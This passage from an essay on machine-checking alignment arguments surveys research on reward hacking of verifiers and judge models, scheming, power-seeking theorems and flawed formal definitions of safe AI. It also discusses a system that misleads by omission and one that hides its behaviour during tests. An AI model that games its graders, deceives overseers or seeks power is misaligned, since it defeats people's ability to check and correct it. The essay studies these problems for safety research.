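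Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided most of this loss of accuracy by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and 56.9% were right after rewriting, compared with 22.3% for a single model doing both jobs. The work could be divided similarly between an AI system that writes an argument in prose and another that formalizes it. But Kim and Lee required only that the rewritten solution reach the same answer. A system formalizing an argument could meet that requirement while changing the premises, as DeepSeek-R1 did when it merged medals won in Tokyo with medals won at the latest Games. Kim and Lee also ran no tests with human readers.

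Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, applied a related idea to full mathematical proofs. They trained a verifier on experts' scores, then used it to reward a model that writes proofs. The first verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right low score while inventing errors. The researchers therefore trained another model to check whether the reported errors were real, and its quality rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The resulting proof writer scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, and experts confirmed the proofs.

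All three projects depend on known answers or expert scores to show when the verifier was wrong. Kirchner and colleagues expect their method to be less useful where such answers are hard to get. They suggest that a verifier trained on questions with answers might generalize to questions without them, but they did not test this. In an alignment argument, the kernel could supply reliable labels for the reasoning, but labels for a premise such as "M makes every model honest" would have to come from the reviewers whose mistakes the training is supposed to correct.

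### Ways to limit the damage

Defenders of formal checking can reply that a short list of premises is easier to attack than an essay, because a critic can examine each premise in turn, including weak points that a writer could pass over quickly in prose. Shao and colleagues found that confirming a flagged error is easier than finding one from scratch, which indirectly supports this reply. The access-rules experiment gives similar support, because the language model that proved harmless there had a narrow, factual job.

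Nobody seems to have tested the reply directly by training one system on essays and another on lists of premises. Bowkis and colleagues say that breaking a task into parts helps only if people can judge the parts more accurately than the whole, and they consider it an open question how far this holds in alignment research. Training would also shape the list of premises. The two premises that replaced P3 are short and harder to refute than P3 was.

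A certificate of validity may make reviewers too generous. *QEDBENCH* (2026) reports that judge models routinely gave partial credit to valid proofs of theorems other than the one asked for. GPT-5.2 Pro gave one such answer 0.25 out of 1 for presenting a coherent proof, while noting that the proof did not address the question.

Developers can instead keep the check out of training and use it only as an audit. This matters more for the reviewers' verdicts than for the kernel's. The kernel is almost always right about validity, so rewarding its approval teaches valid reasoning, although an argument can pass with any premises. Reviewers are often wrong about premises, so rewarding their approval teaches the system where they go wrong.

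The experiments support keeping at least one measure out of training. Zhou and Arunkumar and colleagues could detect the hacking only because they had a hidden answer key or an exact score that they never used in training. Those measures were correct by design, but reviewers can make mistakes. Developers also train most models on human approval for other tasks, so a system may have learned to sound convincing before it writes its first alignment argument.

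Even when the check is left out of training, letting a system keep trying favors work that passes the check, whether or not the work is correct. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each problem and then picked one that the same model approved. The approval rate exceeded the true success rate by 20 percentage points with one program per problem and by 59 points with 16, while true success barely changed. Developers who rely on a check should therefore limit resubmissions and count them, as they would count repeated attempts at an experiment.

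Another proposal is to train on the verdicts of one group of judges and audit with another. The evidence with AI judges is discouraging. In Zhou's main experiment, errors that had evolved to fool one model also fooled others. A Gemma model's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 76% to 92%, and a Llama model's from 48% to 57%. When Zhou trained on the unanimous approval of three models from different companies, a larger model not used in the training went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to accepting 85%. The human judges in Wen and colleagues' study weren't used in training either, since a model or a simple test supplied the reward. Their acceptance of wrong answers also rose, but Chandna and colleagues dispute the setup of those experiments.

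The judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one submitted. It accepted 1.2% of them, compared with 72% when Zhou only told it to recompute the answer before ruling. Zhou also used a stricter version as the reward, in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the submission, and training then did not inflate approval at all. The method requires a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that a program can match exactly. For the weakest judge in the programming test, it made results slightly worse. Zhou leaves open-ended questions to future work, but a reviewer could do something similar for a premise by writing down an estimate of P1's probability, and the best counterexamples they can think of, before reading the author's case for it.

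Developers can also slow the drift by keeping the trained model close to its starting point. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small judge model's scores rose sharply during training while accuracy on a test set peaked early, even though the judge could see the correct answers. A standard penalty for moving too far from the original model prevented most of this, and so did a penalty that favors solutions where small changes to the model have little effect. Both methods limit how much training exploits the judge's weaknesses, but they don't remove those weaknesses.

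Whichever of these they choose, developers could measure the problem before it does harm. Arunkumar and colleagues tested each flawed grader before training by giving it pairs of explanations whose true scores they knew and counting how often it preferred the worse one. This count, the direction of the grader's errors and a short trial run together predicted what kind of failure training would produce, but not how large it would be. Developers could test reviewers in the same way, using arguments with planted false premises. After each round of training, they could repeat the test with new arguments from the trained system. In the invented example, acceptance of false premises would rise from 10% toward 40%. Because someone has to know which premises are false, the test would miss any false premise that its designers also believe.

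## What formal definitions leave out of alignment concepts and arguments

Developers may still not know whether a system is safe even when the translation is faithful, the kernel is correct, the premises are true and no training has taught the author to exploit its reviewers. Under these conditions the conclusion of the formal argument is true, but it may be about a different property that is called "safe", or about a mathematical model that no real system resembles. The author may also have overlooked the most important fact, and the best reasons for a conclusion may not amount to a proof.

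### An "aligned" AI system in Lean

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about agents that rank lotteries, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. If the ranking meets a few conditions, the agent chooses as if it gave every outcome a number, called its utility, and preferred the lottery with the higher average utility. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) formalizes this theorem in Lean and uses the code to define an aligned AI system. `AlignedAIPreferences`, the definition, covers systems that meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and two more, which Li explains in comments.

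| Condition | Li's comment | What the formula requires |
|---|---|---|
| `safetyConstraint` | The AI avoids catastrophic outcomes | For every lottery p that risks a catastrophe, the AI ranks some lottery q at least as high as p |
| `deferencePrinciple` | The AI respects clear human preferences | If humans prefer q to everything to which they prefer p, the AI ranks p at least as high as q |

Every system meets the safety constraint. Any lottery ranks at least as high as itself, so q can be p:

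```lean
example {L : Type} {pref : L → L → Prop} (refl : ∀ p, pref p p) (p : L) :
    ∃ q, pref q p := ⟨p, refl p⟩
```

The formula for Li's deference principle is backward, so a system that likes catastrophes best would satisfy it. Suppose humans consistently prefer a cure for cancer to a catastrophe. They then also prefer the cure to everything they consider worse than the catastrophe, so the formula requires the AI to rank the catastrophe at least as high as the cure. Li's appendix explains the principle correctly, with p and q swapped.

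Neither fault has any effect, because the code has a more basic one in continuity, one of the original conditions. In textbooks, continuity says that if p is better than q and q is better than r, then some gamble between p and r is better than q. Li's version also applies when p and q are equally good, so q can again be p. It then requires some gamble between p and the worse lottery r to be better than p. But another condition, independence, implies that every such gamble is worse than p. Both conditions can hold only if no lottery is better than another. As printed, the definition therefore fits only AI systems that are indifferent between all lotteries, including lotteries that make a catastrophe certain.

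Lean accepts this definition because it is well formed. A test for contradictory conditions would also find nothing wrong, because an indifferent system satisfies the definition. A reviewer could have found the fault by asking for an example of an aligned system that prefers at least one thing to another.

Li describes the safety constraint as establishing "provable upper bounds on catastrophic outcomes", but the code listing contains a definition and no theorem. Defining a kind of system does not show that any real system belongs to it. In a later section on learning from human feedback, Li describes proving that learned reward models meet core conditions of rationality, but the code assumes this as an axiom. The function meant to compute an agent's utilities is a placeholder that returns 0 for every outcome, although a nearby comment lists outputs such as 0.85 for Apple's stock and 0.72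 for Microsoft's.

These mistakes can be fixed, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is true under the textbook conditions. The safety constraint is harder to fix. Requiring some lottery to be strictly better than any that risks a catastrophe is not enough. A system that gives the cure a utility of 1, the catastrophe 0.9 and doing nothing 0 would meet this requirement, because it ranks the certain cure above any lottery that risks a catastrophe. But if the cure were unavailable, the system would choose the catastrophe over doing nothing.

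We could instead require the system to prefer every lottery without a risk of catastrophe to every lottery with one. That conflicts with the textbook version of continuity. If the system prefers the cure to doing nothing and doing nothing to the catastrophe, it must prefer some gamble between the cure and the catastrophe to doing nothing. A system that meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and has these preferences will therefore accept *some* risk of catastrophe. We found this out about the concept of safety by trying to state it exactly.

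### Names that promise too much

In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned AI researchers against naming parts of their programs "understand" or "goal". He wrote that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "understand" is, "until proven innocent", begging the question. He advised calling the loop something like G0034 and seeing whether anyone could then be convinced that it implements part of understanding. Melanie Mitchell quotes the warning in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) and extends it to benchmarks. Researchers name a test after the skill they hope it measures, and when a model does well on a reading test, the press reports that computers are getting better than humans at reading.

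Alexander Turner, an alignment researcher, applies the same advice to his own field in *danger of suggestive terminology*. His list of suspect terms includes "agent", "reward", "optimal" and "power-seeking". For instance, calling a number in a training algorithm "reward" suggests that the system wants it, but the algorithm only uses that number to adjust the system. Turner grants that some of these terms are useful and that researchers need some of them to communicate.

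A verifier could apply McDermott's advice by using two reviewers. The first would receive the formal text with neutral names and write in plain English what each definition requires. The second would compare that description with the original concept. With neutral names, Li's safety constraint becomes "for every p with property G0034, there is a q at least as good as p", and a reader with no expectations about safety has a fair chance of noticing that q can be p. The second reviewer still needs the real names to judge whether G0034 is a good definition of the intended concept.

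### Replacing a concept or changing the subject

No exact definition will match an everyday word like "honest" in every case, because people do not use the word in one exact way. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap accepted this mismatch and described a procedure, explication, for replacing a vague concept with an exact one. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most cases, exact, fruitful (useful for stating general laws or theorems), and as simple as the other requirements allow. For example, zoologists replaced the everyday concept of fish, which once included whales, with a narrower one that excludes them, because the animals it covers have much more in common.

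P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing an ordinary concept with an exact one changes the subject, because it doesn't help someone who is puzzled by the ordinary concept and wants to understand it. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to a person who says, with a sigh, that they wish they understood the human heart. Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, handy for a hundred purposes, but that a specialized cutting tool works better for some.

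Whether Carnap or Strawson is right about an alignment concept depends on what developers want to do with it. Suppose the formal text defines an honest system as one that never asserts what it believes to be false. A researcher who wants to compare training methods may find this definition fruitful, as Carnap hoped. But a company deciding whether to let the system report on its own safety tests needs to know whether the reports will mislead it. The system could truthfully report that it passed thirty-eight of forty tests without mentioning that the two it failed were the important ones. It would meet the definition of honesty and still mislead the company. Strawson's complaint is right in this case, because a theorem that the system never asserts what it believes to be false doesn't answer the company's question.

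The formal text can at least make the substitution visible. The author would use one predicate with the exact definition and a second, undefined predicate for what the company cares about. A separate premise would connect them by stating that any system that never asserts what it believes to be false will not mislead the company about its tests. The kernel would reject a proof that moved from one concept to the other without this premise, and a reviewer could challenge the premise with the example of the thirty-eight tests.

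The connecting premise needs support, however, and only an informal argument can provide it. This is a serious objection to the whole proposal, because people readily accept informal arguments with hidden flaws, and formalization was supposed to reduce that danger. Reviewers who are too easily convinced that a system is honest may also be too easily convinced that a definition captures honesty.

The best reply is that criticizing a definition is easier than producing a good one, and easier than judging a whole essay. One counterexample is enough to show that a definition is flawed, and reviewers can reuse a definition that has survived years of criticism. Cryptographers have worked this way for decades, proposing exact definitions of security, finding attacks that the definitions overlook and improving them. But they found some of those gaps only through new kinds of attack. In 1996, Paul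 Kocher showed that attackers could recover secret keys by measuring how long a computer took to use them. Earlier definitions of security had left out timing. Cryptographers could try such attacks in a laboratory, but a definition of alignment might first fail in a system too capable to test safely.

### Power-seeking: a correct theorem of disputed relevance

Even when a theorem's terms mean exactly what its authors intend, it may have little bearing on real AI systems. The most discussed example in alignment concerns power. Researchers had long suspected that AI systems with very different goals would all try to gain resources and avoid shutdown, while skeptics replied that this projects human instincts onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle part of the dispute mathematically.

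They used Markov decision processes, which model an agent that moves from state to state by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a number, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A policy is optimal if no other policy yields more reward over time, with a discount rate setting how much later rewards count. Turner gives an example in the blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. The agent can take candy or wait. If it waits, it can choose between chocolate and hugging a friend. Once it has one of the three, it keeps it forever.

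An agent that cares enough about the distant future will go wherever the permanent reward is highest. Any three different numbers can be assigned as rewards to candy, chocolate and the hug in six ways. Candy gets the highest number in two of them, so waiting is optimal in the other four. The set of all such reassignments of a reward function is called its orbit. Roughly, the general theorem is that if the options available after one action include a copy of those available after another, the action with more options is optimal for at least half of the orbit of *every* reward function.

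Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the reward per step that an optimal agent can get from there on, averaged over many possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the power of having candy is 1/2, because the agent is stuck with one random number. The power of waiting is 2/3, because the agent can still choose the higher of two random numbers, so waiting counts as seeking power. Shutdown, like having candy, leaves the agent with one random number. If shutdown is one final state and the agent could otherwise reach any of 99 others, shutdown has the highest reward in only 1% of the ways to reassign rewards among these states.

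The theorem's conclusion can fail without its condition about copies. Turner also describes an environment without the necessary symmetry, where about 91% of reward functions drawn from a certain distribution favor the state with fewer choices. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) later strengthened the result for cases where the condition holds, raising the bound from half of each orbit to three quarters in one small environment.

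None of this shows that the next model a company trains will seek power, because companies do not pick reward functions at random and training does not produce optimal policies. Turner and colleagues acknowledged the second point from the start. They left extending the theory to the policies that real systems learn for future work, and made no claim about when large AI systems might seek power.

In May 2023, Turner went further and added a note to the blog post, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He argued that it gives a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training. The theorem assumes an agent that maximizes its reward function, but in training a reward function is used to adjust a system, which may end up pursuing something else or nothing in particular. He recommended the 2022 paper's approach, which doesn't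 assume optimal policies. Nobody had found an error in the proof, so a proof checker would have given the same result before and after he changed his mind.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions a different part of the argument. He separates three claims that people often run together:

- Certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
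- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- They would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

As with shutdown, Thorstad objects that agents have more than one goal. Money would help him achieve many of his, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, and very few people who want money want to rule the world. The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe requires the third claim, which he says the theorems do not establish. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic to such results. The paper argues that the results are more likely to predict what AI systems do if those systems have opportunities to gain absolute or nearly absolute power, but it does not defend the whole argument for catastrophe.

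The theorem refutes the skeptical claim it was aimed at, that power-seeking could arise only from human-like instincts. Turner and colleagues derived power-seeking from the structure of the environment, without assuming any instincts. A simple model is enough to show this. A safety argument that cites the theorem also needs a premise that connects the model to a particular trained system, and the proof doesn't support that premise.

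### A proof that no test can detect all harmful programs

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) proves that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether running them would harm people. If such a test existed, we could take any program T and write a new program that simulates T harmlessly and then harms someone if T finishes. The new program does harm exactly when T finishes, so testing it for harm would show whether T finishes. The test would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve for every case.

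The title suggests much more than the theorem supports. The proof uses nothing about superintelligence and would apply equally to elevator software. It rules out a test that gives a correct answer for every program, but developers could use a test that sometimes answers "don't know" and run only the programs it clears. Lean similarly accepts an ordinary recursive function only if it can establish that the function always finishes. It therefore rejects some functions that would finish, but people still write a great deal of useful code in it.

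The theorem rules out a perfect test for all possible programs, but it doesn't address which systems a cautious test could clear. Defenders of the theorem can reasonably reply that a system able to run any program might be too flexible for a cautious test ever to clear, and that refusing to run it means giving up much of its usefulness, but the theorem doesn't establish that such a system would fail the test.

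### Analogy and explanation

Many alignment arguments are meant to give evidence for their conclusions rather than proof. For example, evolution selected humans for having offspring, yet many people now use contraception. Some researchers infer from this that a system trained to do one thing may come to want another. An author could make the argument deductive by assuming that every process that selects for one thing produces minds that want something else, but this is false, because breeders have selected dogs for friendliness and produced friendly dogs. If the author assumes only that *some* such processes produce such minds, nothing follows about training AI. The author actually believes that evolution is similar enough to training to be some evidence about it, and the important question is how strong that evidence is.

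A related form of reasoning infers the explanation that best fits the evidence. Suppose a model behaves better in tests than in use. One explanation is that it recognizes tests and hides how it would otherwise behave. Another is that the test prompts contain more warnings. If adding the same warnings in ordinary use makes no difference, the first explanation looks better. A formal version could assume that these are the only two explanations, rule out the second and derive the first. The kernel would accept this proof, but the researcher never believed that there were only two explanations.

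Such reasoning also has to allow for new evidence. If someone discovers that the tests all used an older version of the model, the researcher should become less confident that the model was hiding anything. But adding the discovery as a premise to a valid argument doesn't stop the conclusion from following, so the researcher has to reject the premise about the two explanations.

Formal methods can partly address uncertainty by including it in the theorem. The author can assign a probability to each explanation and to the evidence under each explanation, then derive how probable each explanation is given the evidence, instead of proving that the model hides its behavior. Lean can check every step of this derivation, but the author must still supply the initial probabilities, leave room for explanations nobody has thought of, and state how the pieces of evidence depend on one another.

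### Ten papers with one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues give an example of how badly the last of these can go wrong. AI agents write ten research papers, each giving evidence that the next system is not scheming. If the papers are independent, together they make scheming very improbable. But all ten may assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. An error in that theory could undermine all ten at once, so the true probability of scheming is much higher.

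Invented numbers can illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose that the prior probability of scheming is 50%, and that each paper's favorable result is twice as likely if the system is not scheming. Ten independent results then multiply the odds against scheming by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. But suppose that all the papers rely on a theory with an 80% chance of being right, and that if it is wrong, a scheming system produces favorable results as often as any other. Assume also that the theory's truth is independent of whether the system schemes, and that a system that is not scheming produces favorable results equally often whether the theory is right or wrong.

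| Evidence | Probability that the system is scheming |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Ten independent papers | 0.1% |
| Ten papers that rely on the same theory | 17% |
| A thousand papers that rely on the same theory | 17% |
| Ten papers that rely on the same theory and one that does not | 9% |

More papers based on the theory barely lower the probability of scheming, because the remaining doubt is about the theory itself, but one ordinary paper that does not rely on the theory almost halves that probability.

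Lean would accept the calculation behind every row. The first result for ten papers assumes the papers are independent, a premise that takes one line to state and looks technical. The earlier rule for adding up doubts about premises does not need this assumption, but it applies to a single deductive argument and cannot show how separate pieces of evidence strengthen one another.

Bowkis and colleagues expect correlations because AI agents share weights and training data, human reviewers share biases, and researchers share methods and assumptions. Some correlations are easy to spot, as when two papers use the same technique. Others appear only when three or more papers are considered together. If we toss two coins and note whether they match, knowing one of the three facts doesn't help us guess either of the others, but knowing any two gives us the third. Papers can be related in the same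 way, so comparing them two at a time can miss correlations.

The correlations can also change suddenly. If a new system learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that left out this possibility becomes unreliable at the same time.

A partial remedy is to draw the dependencies as a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probability of each claim depends on other claims. Bowkis and colleagues mention this method from existing work on safety cases. The shared theory would then appear once, with arrows to all ten papers, and a program could compute the 17%. But the network contains only the dependencies somebody has thought of. Relying on a few key papers makes the diagram simpler, but developers then have to trust whoever chose them. Bowkis and colleagues also propose having an agent write a few new papers that capture what the whole collection taught. A second agent would try to predict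 the original conclusions from the new papers alone, and its success would measure how much the new papers preserve. That could make the reading manageable, but if the original papers share a mistake, the new papers could repeat it and still do well on this test.

The same difficulty affects proposals to supervise AI by breaking a question into parts. According to Bowkis and colleagues, debate turns a claim into a deductive argument, so putting the parts back together is easy. But they think no existing method satisfactorily recombines the parts of a safety assessment, which are probabilities with complicated dependencies.

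### What nobody wrote down

Lean is good at noticing omissions of one kind. Suppose an author lists three threats and proves that a safety plan handles each of them:

```lean
inductive Threat where
  | liesToUsers | sabotagesCode | copiesItself

theorem all_handled {Handled : Threat → Prop}
    (h1 : Handled .liesToUsers) (h2 : Handled .sabotagesCode)
    (h3 : Handled .copiesItself) : ∀ t, Handled t
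  | .liesToUsers => h1
  | .sabotagesCode => h2
  | .copiesItself => h3
```

If the author deletes the last line, Lean reports a missing case. With all the lines in place, the theorem reads "every threat is handled", but `Threat` contains only the three items the author thought of. If a system might also tamper with the training of its successor, Lean cannot detect that this threat is missing, and the word "every" may give readers confidence that the proof does not justify.

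Another AI system can help find threats missing from the list, because people can usually judge whether a threat it names is real. But they cannot verify its answer if it says the list is complete, and a sycophantic model may say so too readily. Training has the same problem because developers can reward a system for each good consideration it raises but cannot easily penalize it for omitting considerations that neither they nor the system thought of.

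Developers could settle for a lower standard, that the system should be no worse than good human researchers at raising important considerations. Human researchers miss things too, and developers face similar problems when they want AI systems to come up with ideas in other sciences. This standard can also be tested. Bowkis and colleagues suggest, among other experiments, giving agents the notes and code from a finished research project that they have not seen in training, and comparing how well the agents and people continue it. Researchers could count how many of the project's later-discovered problems the agents raise on their own, though this would cover only problems that people have already found.

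Omissions can affect a whole field as well as a single argument. For example, checking that many theorems about lying are correct would not reveal that nobody had studied sabotage. Bowkis and colleagues count steering research among the important tasks that people supervise badly. Steering includes judging which directions are worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough.

Miranda, too, leaves the choice of questions to people, despite thinking that formal language could express most of what people care about. Miranda regards this choice as the most important thing a researcher does and suspects that machines may be unable to take it over, because knowing what a human wants may require being human. Miranda also discusses Gödel's theorem that some true statements have no proof. That limit has little to do with the difficulties above, because Li's definition, the power-seeking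 theorem and the list of threats all either have valid proofs or need none.

Some kinds of conceptual work keep more of their value than others when formalized, even if Miranda is right that almost everything can be *expressed* formally.

| Work, from least to most lost | What the formal text can keep | What people must still judge |
|---|---|---|
| A counterexample to a general claim | The claim and the case that refutes it | Whether the case is possible and anyone relied on the claim |
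| A proof that no method of a certain kind can work | The assumptions and the whole proof | Whether real methods are of that kind |
| A definition of a concept such as agency | Everything that follows from the definition | Whether it fits the concept and its intended use |
| A forecast based on analogy or explanation | The calculation | The probabilities and the alternatives considered |
| An overall safety assessment | The deductive parts and the stated dependencies | Unknown dependencies and missing threats |
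| A choice of research directions | Very little | Nearly everything |

One document can contain several of these kinds of work. In a safety assessment, developers could formalize a proof that a certain attack is impossible under stated assumptions. They could leave any comparison with evolution or weighing of ten related papers in prose, where readers can see that these are matters of judgment.

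## What machine checking has achieved on philosophical, alignment and safety arguments

Philosophical arguments have the longest record of formal checking among conceptual arguments. Much of this work concerns an argument for God's existence that Kurt Gödel sketched in 1970, and the work shows what theorem provers can find in a short argument that experts have already read closely.

### The contradiction in Gödel's axioms

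The only notion Gödel leaves undefined is that of a positive property, roughly one that a perfect being should have. An individual is Godlike if it has every positive property. Three of his axioms are that exactly one of any property and its opposite is positive, that any property a positive property necessarily entails is also positive, and that necessary existence is positive. He meant to derive that a Godlike being necessarily exists.

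Gödel defined necessary existence in terms of essence. He called a property an essence of an individual if it entails every property the individual has. An individual exists necessarily if, for each of its essences, every possible world contains something with that essence.

Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo gave the axioms to an automated prover, LEO-II, which derived a contradiction from them. *Computer Science and Metaphysics* traces it to properties that nothing can have, such as being different from oneself. In the modal logics usually assumed for the argument, the reasoning goes as follows:

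1. A property that nothing can have entails every property, because there is never a case where something has the one and lacks the other. It is therefore an essence of every individual.
2. If an individual existed necessarily, something would have to have this impossible property. So nothing can exist necessarily.
3. Necessary existence is then itself a property that nothing can have, so it entails its own opposite.
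4. Necessary existence is positive, so its opposite is positive too. But only one of them can be.

LEO-II found the key step by blind guessing, trying "different from itself" as a value for a variable. Philosophers had missed the contradiction, but Dana Scott's version of the argument had already removed it by requiring an individual to have its own essence, which blocks step 1. According to *A Simplified Variant of Gödel's Ontological Argument* (Benzmüller, 2022), Scott found the extra clause natural and did not know that it repaired anything. The discovery therefore revealed an overlooked error but did little to weaken the defenders' position, since they could use Scott's version.

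Scott's version also has an unwelcome consequence, which philosophers call modal collapse, that whatever is true is necessarily true. If it is raining, a Godlike being has the property of existing while it rains. Being Godlike is an essence of any Godlike being, so anything Godlike in any possible world has this property too. Every possible world contains a Godlike being, so it rains in every possible world. The same argument applies to any other truth, so nothing could have been otherwise, which seems to rule out free will.

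Jordan Howard Sobel found the collapse by hand in 1987, and provers later confirmed it. C. Anthony Anderson and Melvin Fitting changed the argument to avoid the collapse, and later computer studies confirmed that their changes work. But Srećko Kovač suggested in 2012 that Gödel may have wanted the collapse. Checking the proof by machine does not show which of these philosophers is right.

### Counterexamples and cheap proofs

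In 2026, Odifreddi and Gomes argued that any argument of this type leads to the collapse. They started from the fact that Gödel's positive properties form an ultrafilter. This means roughly that the collection contains exactly one of each property and its opposite, as well as whatever its members entail, separately or together. They claimed that if God generates the ultrafilter, the collapse is unavoidable.

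Benzmüller (2026), in *Demodalising Gödel's God?*, answered with a counterexample small enough to check by hand, with two possible worlds and one individual. In each world, the positive properties are exactly the ones this individual has there, so the individual is Godlike in both. It rains only in the second world, so "it is raining" is true there but not necessarily true. This refutes modal collapse, the claim that every truth is necessary. Anthropic's Claude helped with the formal version, and Isabelle's kernel checked it.

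Benzmüller also proved that, given the ultrafilter structure, the collapse is equivalent to the condition that positive properties stay positive in every possible world. Gödel's axioms include this condition, so the collapse still follows in his argument. If Odifreddi and Gomes meant a single ultrafilter that is the same in all worlds, their claim is correct for Gödel's notion of positivity. Benzmüller concedes this and says that the remaining disagreement is over whether the condition counts as part of the "ultrafilter structure", so formal checking narrowed the dispute to the meaning of that phrase.

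The same paper explains why automated provers could not derive from Gödel's repaired axioms that a Godlike being is possible, a failure that readers had misunderstood. Benzmüller shows that this does not follow if the axiom about combining positive properties covers only two at a time. In one counterexample, the individuals are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A property is positive if all but finitely many numbers have it, and further properties are added until exactly one of each pair of opposites is positive. "Being different from n" is then positive for every number n, so no number has all the positive properties. Every counterexample has infinitely many individuals or infinitely many worlds, so a finite search like Nitpick's could never have found one. Gödel had covered this case in a marginal note that extends the axiom to any number of properties.

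Valid proofs can also fail to convince the person who wanted them. In July 2026, Benzmüller gave a talk on three questions that he and Scott had left open about versions of Gödel's argument, and suggested that AI systems might help. Within a day, there were proofs for the questions in the weaker of the two logics. Benzmüller did not circulate them because they seemed to refer to particular possible worlds, which Isabelle's language allows but the argument's modal logic does not.

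*Proofs Without Nominals* settles the questions without nominals. Its first proofs apply the axiom about combining positive properties to an empty collection. If no Godlike being exists, the axiom then makes that absence a positive property, and the answers follow "too cheaply to convince". Benzmüller therefore restricted the axiom to collections of at least two different properties and proved the answers again, though one version of the argument needed a further change. He also had a program examine the proofs of all 427 facts in his earlier work with Scott. It certified that 313 stayed within the logic of the argument. The other 114 contained terms that a prover had introduced, and he supplied new proofs that the program could certify.

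An AI-written alignment argument could exploit an axiom in the same way. Its proof would pass the kernel, and someone would have to notice that the proof applied the axiom to a case nobody had meant it to cover.

### A paradox in the theory of abstract objects

The philosopher Edward Zalta has spent decades on a formal theory of abstract objects, in which an object can have a property in two ways. Allan Pinkerton, a real detective, *exemplifies* being a detective. Sherlock Holmes never existed, so he does not exemplify being a detective, but he *encodes* it because the novels describe him as one. The theory's central axiom is that for any condition on properties, some abstract object encodes exactly the properties that meet it.

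An axiom this broad risks paradox. Let K be the property of encoding some property that one does not exemplify. By the axiom, some object encodes K and nothing else. If this object exemplifies K, it encodes a property that it does not exemplify. K is the only property it encodes, so it does not exemplify K. If it does not exemplify K, then it encodes a property that it does not exemplify, so it exemplifies K. Zalta knew of this paradox and had blocked it by banning expressions like the one that defines K.

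Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2017) report in *Mechanizing Principia Logico-Metaphysica in Functional Type Theory* that the ban had a loophole. While building the theory in Isabelle, Daniel Kirchner could not derive a standard rule for certain expressions containing the word "the". The rule says that an object has the property of being such-and-such exactly if it *is* such-and-such. He then assumed the rule for these expressions and derived a contradiction. The ban did not apply inside descriptions such as "the thing that is identical to x and encodes a property it does not exemplify", so one could use a description to define a property equivalent to K.

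Zalta revised the theory to allow the expressions that had led to the contradiction without assuming that each one stands for a property. The revision also led to a new definition of what it means for a term to refer, and according to Kirchner and colleagues it sacrificed no important theorems. This is the clearest recorded case of a machine-assisted finding that changed a philosopher's position. The circumstances were unusually favorable because Zalta was part of the team, had already written his theory in exact axioms, and could not defend a theory that contradicted itself.

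### Gewirth's argument for rights

Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* argues that a moral principle follows from what it means to act. In outline, anyone who acts for a purpose regards that purpose as good. Freedom and well-being are necessary for achieving any purpose, so every agent must regard its own freedom and well-being as necessary goods. It must therefore claim a right to them and, by the same reasoning, accept that every other agent has that right.

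Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, formalized this argument in Isabelle, which can verify the proof on a laptop in under a second. To make it valid, they had to add premises that Gewirth had not stated:

- If an agent necessarily regards something as good, and it is possible, then it ought to be pursued.
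- Someone interferes with a state of affairs exactly if that state of affairs is not possible in the agent's actual circumstances.
- If something ought to be the case, then it ought to be possible.

The last one replaces Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can", and they think it is closer to Gewirth's own text. They describe the problems they fixed as minor.

But the added premises contain much of the argument's moral content. The first leads from what an agent values to what ought to happen, and a critic who doubts that anyone's values create obligations will reject it. The second works in both directions, so read literally, it implies that if an illness makes someone's well-being impossible, somebody is interfering with it. Nitpick confirmed that the axioms are consistent by finding a model, but the model contains only one individual, so it shows little about duties between people.

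In 2014, András Kornai proposed using Gewirth's principle to limit what artificial general intelligence would do. He argued that a system that recognized itself and humans as agents would contradict itself if it violated human rights. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe their work as a first step toward assessing this idea and say that its value does not depend on Kornai being right. The verified proof does not show that an AI system would accept the premises or act on what they imply.

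Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's work gives defenders and critics of Gewirth's principle an exact list of premises to argue about. It was not intended to defend Gewirth, and the two researchers do not report that it led anyone to accept or reject the principle.

### A theorem about debate

Alignment theory has fewer cases, and the best documented one concerns debate between AI systems. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) ask how much human judgment is needed to check a long piece of work. In one of their examples, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn and writes a plan to find the studies, leave out those with clear flaws, and combine the rest statistically. People could judge whether any one study is flawed, but there may be too many studies to judge them all.

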